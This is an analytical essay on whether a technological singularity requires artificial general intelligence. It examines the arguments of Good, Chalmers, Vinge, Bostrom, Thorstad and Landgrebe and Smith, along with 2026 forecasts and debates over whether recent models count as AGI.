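# Does the singularity depend on artificial general intelligence, and is there less to worry about without it?

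## The argument and its terms

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which humans can no longer predict or control the change driven by artificial intelligence (AI). It is like driving on an unlit road too fast to stop within the distance the headlamps light up, so that the driver can't see what is coming in time to brake. Vernor Vinge in 1993 and Ray Kurzweil in 2005 popularized the idea, and philosophers and AI researchers have argued about it since.

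A common reply to the argument for a singularity is that only a machine with the full breadth of human intelligence could set one off, and that such a machine does not exist or cannot exist. People who make this reply conclude that worrying about a singularity is pointless and draws attention from more immediate harms. The reply combines several claims, and its central term, "general intelligence", has no agreed meaning.

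### The terms

Narrow AI is AI that is competent at one task or a limited group of tasks. The pocket calculator is an extreme case. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) uses it as an example of a machine that is both superhuman and narrow.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most or all intellectual tasks. Like a capable new colleague, it could reconcile the accounts, draft a contract and learn an unfamiliar booking system within a week. Definitions differ, however. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in Caporal (2026), *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests for AI, defines it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human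 can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that does most paid work after training on most of the internet might meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's.

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program on a phone already plays far better than the world champion, and a superintelligence would have a similar advantage over the best humans in law, physics and engineering as well. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence.

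Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next. Toolmakers do something similar when they use a lathe to cut the parts of a more accurate lathe. Humans may still do part of the work, as the toolmaker does.

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI systems building better AI systems. It is the best-known route to a singularity, and I. J. Good described it in 1965. Steady exponential growth can be too slow to produce one. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) calculates that a quantity growing at 2 per cent a year needs almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years still needs twenty. Most models of an explosion are therefore hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself rises as intelligence grows. If the first doubling takes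 eight months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … months, a sum that never passes 16. Intelligence after *t* months is then 16 / (16 − *t*) times its starting level, which on paper becomes infinite at month 16. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at month 18.

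No real quantity becomes infinite, but proponents only need growth of this kind to last long enough to leave humans far behind. Thorstad gives a good example of how such a projection can fail, a 1960 model that extended hyperbolic population growth to an infinite number of people in 2026.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, and arguments about takeoff are about how fast it happens. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) describe an example in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario from their AI Futures Project, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within the year 2027.

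### The argument in steps

With the terms in place, the common reply looks like this:

1. A singularity would come about through an intelligence explosion.
2. An intelligence explosion needs AGI.
3. There is no AGI.
4. So no singularity is on its way.
5. If no singularity is on its way, AI gives no serious cause for concern.
6. Worry about the singularity has meanwhile drawn attention from nearer risks, such as biased software or lost jobs.
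7. So the worry is misplaced, and people should turn to the nearer risks.

Steps 1 and 2 amount to the *dependence claim*, that without AGI there can be no singularity. Step 5, combined with the earlier steps, gives the *reassurance claim*, that without AGI there is no serious cause for concern. Step 6 is the *distraction claim*. People tend to accept or reject the whole argument, though any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false.

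Dependence could be true while reassurance and distraction are false. Even if an intelligence explosion requires AGI, criminals might still use narrow AI to shut down a power grid, which would be a serious cause for concern. Hearing about the singularity might also make the public worry more about every kind of AI risk, including bias.

The complaint that the singularity distracts from other harms can also hold on its own, even if the long-term outcomes are real. If narrow systems could start an intelligence explosion and ordinary AI also did serious harm, legislators who held hearings only on the explosion would be neglecting that harm. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence made a similar complaint in a report that Thorstad quotes at the start of his paper, where it lamented a tendency to dwell on radical long-term outcomes.

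The reassurance claim is harder to separate from the dependence claim. If an explosion could happen without AGI, then the absence of AGI is reassuring only to someone who expects the explosion to end well. Some advocates do, and Thorstad mentions the hope that advanced systems would give every living person a second life as a digital simulation. So reassurance could be true while dependence is false, provided that narrow AI does no other serious harm and has not drawn attention away from nearer risks. Few people who use the argument would want to rely on these assumptions.

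The argument is also in tension with itself, because anyone who complains that nearer risks are neglected has already granted that AI without AGI is cause for concern. To keep both claims, the sceptic has to narrow the reassurance to something like "no cause for concern on the scale of a catastrophe", which is a weaker claim than most listeners take it to be.

A sceptic about the singularity doesn't need step 3 either. Thorstad divides earlier critics into those who attack the concept of general intelligence and those who deny that machines will soon reach the human level. He grants proponents both points for the sake of argument and attacks their growth assumptions instead, arguing in part that good ideas become harder to find. In a footnote he allows that proponents may be able to restate their case without the concept of general intelligence, as the philosopher David Chalmers tried to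 do in 2010. If they can, step 2 is doubtful regardless of step 3.

### Three readings of "there is no AGI"

Step 3 is ambiguous. A speaker may mean that AGI is impossible, that nobody has built it, or that it is decades away.

If AGI is impossible and the dependence claim is true, an intelligence explosion will never happen. This is the only reading that could rule one out for good, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defend it. It is also by far the hardest to establish, since it has to cover every design anyone might ever try.

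Nobody has built AGI, but from this we can conclude only that no explosion driven by AGI has begun, not that none ever will. In 1902 nobody had built a powered aeroplane that could carry a pilot in controlled flight, and the Wright brothers flew one in December 1903.

If AGI is decades away, it may be sensible to spend most of today's effort on today's harms. But a late date only justifies postponing a concern, and only for as long as the forecast holds up. The common reply is persuasive in large part because the speaker offers evidence that AGI does not exist yet, and the listener feels as reassured as if AGI were impossible.

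### Whether AGI already exists

Even the modest reading, that nobody has built AGI, is in dispute in late 2026. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people may look back on this time, and perhaps this model, as the moment AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote three days later that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold, and that the field has no generally accepted test.

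The strongest evidence for Astra is its result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 per cent when software designed around OpenAI's own features also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. In a run with that software, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals, unlike most of what people deal with. Live Science also reports that Astra scored no higher than OpenAI's previous model on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

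Much of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, because the range of things one could ask of them was open-ended. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* (2026) reports that the research firm Forrester classes Astra as an early form of competent AGI, while conceding that what it learns is confined to a single session and that it collaborates unreliably. The AGI Society finds the published evidence insufficient. Ben Goertzel, who helped champion the term AGI when it was unfashionable, uses Astra and told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster.

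Newer models have not settled the matter. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick sets a fairly low standard, requiring only that a system match the majority of experts in most of the intellectual work that a person can do on a computer. He judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it. The model wrote a research paper that he considered better than what he expects from second-year doctoral students, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #197*, found more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

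The claim that nobody has built AGI is therefore true under demanding definitions and false under lenient ones. It is a poor reason for reassurance, because changing the definition doesn't change what the machines can do. The relevant ability for an intelligence explosion is the ability to do AI research, which a system might have while failing half the tests for AGI.

### When forecasters expect it

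The main support for "decades away" is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong records in prediction. The experts' median year for AGI, 2050, is often quoted, but it is conditional on more than half of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert put the chance of that at 80 per cent. If it happens, the experts gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80 per cent gives an overall chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039. Superforecasters gave the same 80 per cent and a median year of 2047.

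The definition is also strict. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A machine that did excellent AI research at ten times a researcher's wage would not count, though an AI company might be willing to pay for it.

The survey closed on 11 May 2026, and its panel may have underestimated the pace of AI progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the longest software task an AI would complete four times out of five would be 3.4 hours long. Before the survey ended, a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters had underestimated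 it most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Eighteen months of fast progress weaken the case for relying on a forecast for 2050, though they don't prove the forecast wrong.

Several prominent forecasts of AGI have moved closer since October. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, now expects it in two to three years, down from the five to ten he gave in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He sets a high bar for AGI, proposing to train a system on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915 (Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). He has also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments pay attention, which is a reason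 to discount it a little.

In November METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that AI development at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical pace, mostly because of help from AI. Within days, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term means a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is much closer to AGI, would arrive before 2028. Their forecasts bear on whether the singularity depends on AGI because they expect AI that specialises in AI research to come first and to help build the more general kind.

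There are good reasons for caution about the new dates. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, so outsiders cannot check it. Even thezvi, who shares the alarm, puts the chance of the superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent in *Quickly, There’s No Time* and thinks some people are overreacting. The forecasters also change their minds often. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, according to *a visualization of changing agi timelines* (2026). "Decades away" remains a respectable opinion, but it is not settled enough to justify ignoring the subject.

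Five of the cases below test the dependence claim: Good's 1965 argument; Landgrebe and Smith's argument for impossibility; the program AlphaEvolve, which speeds up AI training; the automation of research at Anthropic and OpenAI; and a growth model of how much of that research AI must take over. Scenarios of catastrophe without an explosion test the reassurance claim. Experiments on public attention and recent laws in Europe and California test the distraction claim.

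## I. J. Good's argument of 1965 and how much generality it needs

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in a single paragraph. Step by step, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities.
2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
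3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

It follows from the definition that the machine would be a better designer than any human. The explosion doesn't follow without further argument, part of which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies in *The Singularity*. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine humans can design. But it designs better than humans do, so it can design something better than that, and therefore better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines. Good must also assume that the improvements keep coming quickly and don't shrink, and the most serious objections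 to his argument are to this assumption.

Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, but his inference uses only one of them, designing machines. A machine that far surpassed humans at this could design a better designer even if it was very bad at contract law and poetry. Full generality is sufficient for the third step of the argument, but Good never shows that it is necessary.

The conclusion does get weaker if we start with a machine that specializes in designing machines. Its design skill grows, but machines surpass human intelligence across the board only if the specialist builds something broader than itself. That is conceivable, since programmers have written chess programs that easily beat them at chess.

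A better reply for a defender of the dependence claim is that designing intelligent machines may itself take general intelligence. Good thought people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both before they could build an ultraintelligent machine. A designer who has to learn neuroscience and judge which experiments are worth running is not very narrow. If all AI research is like this, the dependence claim may be true, but the reason would be what the research requires, which Good's paragraph doesn't discuss.

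### Good's earlier versions

Good had required less of the machine a few years earlier. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can put it to work designing a better one, and an explosion will follow. He didn't require it to beat humans at everything, but he expected people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines afterwards, so he probably had a fairly broad machine in mind.

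He also guessed that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was close to a "critical size", so there would be only a short time between having no very good machines and having many excellent ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he hoped would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes a plainly general machine. Good thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With more money, people could then build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and with a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

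Good also considered what would happen if machine intelligence had a ceiling. He thought machines with "a modicum of intelligence" and an immense memory would still almost certainly transform scientific research, but that the main hope of explosive progress would then lie with specially bred human geniuses. This slightly supports the dependence claim, because Good didn't expect limited machines to set off an explosion. It also shows that he didn't think only artificial intelligence could cause one.

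Good's predictions of when someone would build an ultraintelligent machine were badly wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that it would happen before the end of the century. These failures are a reason to distrust his forecasts, but they aren't evidence about what would happen if such a machine existed.

### Where Chalmers assumes human-level intelligence

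Chalmers restated the argument so that opponents could see exactly what they would have to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his label for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
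2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. Each premise also has the condition that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A nuclear war or a ban on the research could stop them.

He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely on other hardware, and that the emulation would be AI. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour here, so a critic who thinks the emulation would understand nothing can still accept the argument.

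To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on what he calls an extendible method, a way of building intelligent systems that can itself be improved to yield more intelligent ones. Human reproduction is not extendible, because couples can't have cleverer children by getting better at it. According to The New Atlantis, Chalmers said in a talk that brain emulation isn't extendible either. This is a difficulty for his argument, because he uses emulation to show that AI will come, and emulation might not go beyond the human level. LessWrong's *Extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence* summarizes his view that programming looks more promising, since all known software seems open to improvement.

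The argument therefore starts from human-level intelligence, but it depends on it less than it seems to. The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether the method of building AI can be improved, and human engineers could do the improving. The human-level system shows that they have found a method that works. Machines have to take over the design work only at the step from AI+ to AI++, which depends on their designing better than humans.

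The generality comes mostly from the way Chalmers measures intelligence. He assumes, as a simplification, that every system has an intelligence value on a single scale. A brilliant designer that can't follow a conversation has no natural place on such a scale. Chalmers acknowledges that people might question the assumption, and as Thorstad notes, he could replace intelligence with some other quantity. If that quantity is the ability to design systems, the whole argument is about design ability. In the talk, Chalmers required only that an intelligence be able to create one smarter than itself, and said that the original "need not be very smart".

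Some writers make human-level AI part of the definition of an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, describe it as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. This makes it almost true by definition that an intelligence explosion depends on human-level AI. But people would have just as much reason to care about an equally fast chain of events started by a specialist machine, whatever they called it.

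### Vinge's other routes

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, lists four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
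- Biologists improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first route clearly requires AGI. The biological route may not involve a thinking machine. In the others, people can supply the general intelligence while machines supply speed, memory and skill at particular tasks.

Vinge called the combination of people and machines "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He claimed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get the top score on any written intelligence test. He proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and he suspected that the internet might cause the singularity before anything else.

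If any of these routes can work, a singularity doesn't depend on artificial general intelligence. Someone could still make the weaker claim that it needs superhuman intelligence of some kind, and Vinge would agree. He calls "superhumanity" the essence of the singularity and says that without it we would get only "a glut of technical riches". But the weaker claim is much less useful for dismissing the singularity, because evidence that machines lack general intelligence is not evidence that people with machines can't exceed today's human limits.

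The list shows other conceivable routes, but it is poor evidence that any of them would work. An intelligence explosion needs each improvement to help produce the next, and a workstation that helps its user pass a written test has not made the user much better at designing workstations. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he based that range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. But he recognized that extra hardware doesn't necessarily make a mind better. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever produce a human insight.

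His account of how the singularity might fail to happen is more useful here. In it, people can't automate the increasingly complex design work behind hardware progress, so that progress levels off, leaving very powerful machines but no runaway improvement. Good's inference relies on automating the same activity, design.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but he ended up unconvinced. One of his reviewers warned that amplification could create a "rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that humans have evolved over millions of years to be competitive, while a newly built machine might not be. A singularity without AGI would therefore not necessarily be safer.

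### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis more narrowly than Vinge does. On his definition, the general intelligence of artificial agents grows at an accelerating rate through self-improvement, until it brings about a fundamental break in human history. This excludes people with enhanced brains, because they are not artificial agents, and a machine that becomes superb only at chip design, because its intelligence is not general. A singularity in this sense requires AI to become general at some point, but not necessarily by the time the growth begins.

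Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that growth would run away once machines came close to human general intelligence.

Thorstad's simplest argument, which by itself only sets the standard of proof, is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Most advocates of the singularity hypothesis expect machines to become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and Thorstad thinks we should give this a low probability until someone produces strong evidence for it.

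Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He stresses that the difficulty lies in the problem, not the researcher, so an artificial researcher would face it too. Whether a fast-growing workforce of AI researchers could make up for it depends on estimates presented with the growth model below.

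The third reason is bottlenecks. If a share *f* of the time a process takes can be sped up by a factor *s*, and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. When *f* is nine-tenths, the gain can never exceed tenfold, however large *s* is. In AI development, the slow parts might include building chip factories or generating electricity.

The same arithmetic is the best support for the claim that the singularity depends on AGI. People have to do whatever a narrow system can't, and they do it at human speed, so the less of AI research a system covers, the sooner human work limits the speedup. But the system only needs to cover the tasks of AI research, which is much less than most definitions of AGI require. Progress can also speed up a great deal before it reaches that limit. A tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year,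 even if research never got any faster than that.

The fourth reason is that hardware faces physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and packing more of them onto a chip takes more energy than the chip can safely handle. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near them. Physical limits guarantee that growth ends somewhere, but not necessarily close to the human level. They are also less of an obstacle to an explosion driven by better software on existing chips.

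Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

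The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because it uses Elo ratings. On the Elo scale, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Whether progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends partly on the scale. Thorstad could fairly reply that it is up to advocates to say which scale measures intelligence and why.

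### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's argument requires each generation of machines to improve on the last by at least as much as the previous generation did. He supports this with his proportionality thesis, that any gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, a system 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer would design one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself.

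The outcome depends heavily on whether this holds exactly. If every generation gains 10 per cent, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. If each gain is instead nine-tenths of the previous one, so that 10 per cent is followed by 9 and then 8.1, intelligence never reaches three times its starting level.

Chalmers supports the thesis mainly with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing helped to design a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, and that it can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing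 computers, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater design ability.

That objection counts against both Chalmers's argument and the idea that general intelligence drives the loop. If design ability can vary separately from intelligence, a machine might be very good at design without being very intelligent. The Turing example also fails to show that design ability passes from one generation to the next, because, as Thorstad says, it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything at all.

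Nick Bostrom's argument, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is more explicit about growth. He divides the effort that goes into improving AI, weighted by its quality, by the difficulty of making further improvements. He calls the effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance":

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

If the AI does the design work, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*, the form of growth depends on whether improvements become easier as the system becomes more intelligent. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of change is proportional to *I*, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the rate is proportional to *I*², and growth is hyperbolic. Bostrom uses this second case to derive a curve that becomes infinite at month 18.

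Bostrom says they might, and appeals to Moore's law, the historical doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. He supposes that AI doubles in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant human effort, which would mean that recalcitrance falls as capacity rises. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on labour and capital. Intelligence also didn't double each time the hardware did. He argues that the history, read correctly, suggests that recalcitrance rises, in which case Bostrom's equation doesn't give even exponential growth. This is his most effective criticism, because it removes the evidence for the assumption that makes the curve hyperbolic.

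Thorstad is less convincing on some of Bostrom's other suggestions. Bostrom notes that an AI could improve by absorbing the contents of, for example, the Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that humanity already has that knowledge and it has helped us only to a limited extent. But no single person has read more than a small fraction of the library, so our experience is a poor guide to what one mind could do with all of it. Thorstad is more convincing against Bostrom's suggestion that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, because Bostrom gives no evidence that we are only one insight away.

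Thorstad's objections would be just as strong if an undisputed AGI existed. The easy discoveries would already have been made, and chip factories would still take time to build. An AGI that matched a good human researcher would add researchers, possibly millions of them, but it wouldn't make the remaining problems easier. So in his view AGI would not be enough for an intelligence explosion, and nothing in Good's paragraph shows that it would be necessary.

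Thorstad claims only that advocates of an explosion have not met the burden of proof, not that an explosion is physically impossible. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the stronger claim that machines can never have the general intelligence an explosion would require.

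## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that the singularity needs general AI

Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, first published in 2022, they argue that a singularity is impossible because it would need AGI, which they think is impossible. They expect narrow AI to bring great benefits.

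Landgrebe and Smith's argument rules out a singularity only if a singularity requires AGI and AGI is impossible. If either claim is false, the other is no reassurance.

### Why they think AGI is impossible

In simplified form, the first half runs as follows:

- A1. To build an AGI, people would need technology with an intelligence at least comparable to that of humans.
- A2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (the brain and the rest of the nervous system) in software.
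- B1. To emulate a system's behaviour in software, people would need a mathematical model that lets them predict that behaviour.
- B2. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- B4. So nobody can emulate it in software.
- C. So AGI is impossible.

Under Landgrebe and Smith's definition, an AI is an AGI if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that its level of intelligence is "either equivalent to or greater than that of human beings". The second is that it can deal with the problems people face in their surroundings about as well as people do, or better. A machine that coped as well as a person would meet the second condition however it worked internally. Step A1 uses only the first condition, so it needs the further assumption that nothing can cope as well as a person without being as intelligent as one.

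Landgrebe and Smith do assume this, because they think that coping with the human world means dealing with new situations and that this takes intelligence. They borrow their definition of intelligence from the philosopher Max Scheler, for whom an organism behaves intelligently when it responds appropriately, suddenly and without trial and error to a situation that is new to it and to its species.

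They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can predict almost exactly from equations. A nuclear reactor is a logic system as long as it is under control, and it becomes a complex one when it gets out of control. They list seven marks of a complex system, any one of which is enough:

- It evolves, so the range of states it can be in changes over time.
- Its parts interact in ways that depend on which parts they are.
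- Several physical forces act in it at once.
- It is non-ergodic, meaning that averages over time or space leave out information about how it behaves.
- It is driven by energy from outside.
- Its behaviour depends on its context.
- It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later.

If an error in measuring the starting state of a chaotic system doubles every second, an error of one part in a million grows as large as the measured quantity in about 20 seconds, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only another ten seconds.

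Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can build a "synoptic and adequate" model of such a system, meaning one that covers the whole system and is good enough for engineers to build a machine that meets their requirements. They don't deny that people can model parts or aspects of it. They use "emulation" to mean one thing imitating another's behaviour, so they aren't demanding a copy made of living cells.

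They also distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Something is technically impossible if today's technology can't do it, and their example is controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it uses. This kind can be short-lived. A few months after the book came out, an American laboratory got more energy from a fusion target than its lasers delivered to it, though the laboratory as a whole still used far more than it produced. Something is physically impossible if it would break a law of physics. Something is mathematically impossible if it requires solving a mathematical problem that has no solution, however good our data, computers and brains are.

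Landgrebe and Smith claim that AGI is impossible in the mathematical sense. One of their examples of this kind of impossibility is the halting problem, which is to write a program that can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing's 1936 work shows that nobody can write one. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used it to predict whether the second program would stop, and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

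### Whether a machine has to copy the brain

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2023) points out that Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of this kind. Rapaport is a computer scientist at Smith's university and doesn't defend the singularity. He rejects step A2 because most AI researchers want a machine that does what the mind does, whether or not it does it in the same way.

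He distinguishes simulation, which requires only the right output for each input, from emulation, which also requires following the same procedure in detail. A pocket calculator simulates a child doing long multiplication on paper because it gets the same product. To emulate her, it would also have to work out the same rows of figures and add them up in the same order. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin as saying that we can fly although we still don't understand feathers.

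Landgrebe and Smith have since replied to several critics, including Rapaport. They say that a computer is always a logic system, and that it doesn't become a complex system just because its output resembles that of one. This may be true, but under the second half of their definition, a machine that copes as well as a person is an AGI even if it is a logic system.

Their case is much stronger against emulating a brain directly, which Chalmers argues will lead to human-level AI. An anonymous reviewer of their book, in *Your Book Review* (2023), gives the example of a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped all the connections between those neurons and still can't model how the worm behaves. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. But unless emulation is the only route to AGI, this difficulty is a reason to expect AGI by another route, or to expect emulation late.

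### How good a model has to be

Rapaport also thinks that Landgrebe and Smith demand too much accuracy. He quotes their claim that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers don't have that reliability either, and he suggests asking whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total than people do. People get by in a complex world with a partial and often mistaken picture of it, and he sees no reason why a machine couldn't.

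Landgrebe and Smith reply that their argument doesn't depend on perfection. They say we don't understand how even a parrot finds food in an unfamiliar situation, and so have no idea how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness. They are right that "adequate" doesn't have to mean perfect. But if it only means good enough, they can no longer claim mathematical certainty. A mathematician might prove that nobody can predict a chaotic system exactly and forever, but no theorem shows that a machine will never be good enough for a job, because how good it has to be depends on the job.

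A mathematical impossibility may rule out little in practice, as one of Landgrebe and Smith's own examples shows. There is no general formula for the exact motion of three or more bodies that attract one another by gravity, but engineers calculate the paths of spacecraft step by step, accurately enough to reach other planets.

Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith come closest to a logical argument when they say that any approximation of a complex system will deviate exponentially from reality. This is true for chaotic systems, as the doubling error shows, and it would prevent anyone from predicting what a particular person will say next Tuesday. But an AGI doesn't have to match any particular person. If someone made two exact copies of a brain and only one heard a door slam, the two would soon be thinking different thoughts, but both would still be intelligent.

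Step B1 is also weak because engineers often build things whose behaviour they can't predict from equations. In their reply to critics, Landgrebe and Smith say that there is no mathematical model of how tyres slow down a car, and that testing a machine need not be mathematical. Landgrebe has also compared the design of neural networks to alchemy, because designers try out different data and structures until something works. *Your Book Review* suggests that complexity may therefore rule out formal guarantees that an AI is safe, rather than the AI itself, in which case the book's argument would be a reason to fear AI.

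### Known mathematics and all mathematics

Even if AGI did require a predictive model of the brain, the argument would work only if step B2 also held for mathematics nobody has invented yet. Rapaport says Landgrebe and Smith show at most that today's methods fail. He cites their own wording, such as their claim that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model".

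Landgrebe and Smith reply that a method for modelling complex systems would have to be a greater discovery than the calculus, and they say that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded it would never come. "We are not holding our breath," Smith says in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022). But Newton and Leibniz did invent the calculus, so major mathematical discoveries do happen, and the opinion of two great physicists doesn't prove that this one never will.

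Rapaport gives an example of how easily a survey of known methods can miss something. Landgrebe and Smith say a computer can handle only three types of mathematical logic. Rapaport names three more, including relevance logic, which AI researchers at Buffalo had worked on for some forty years.

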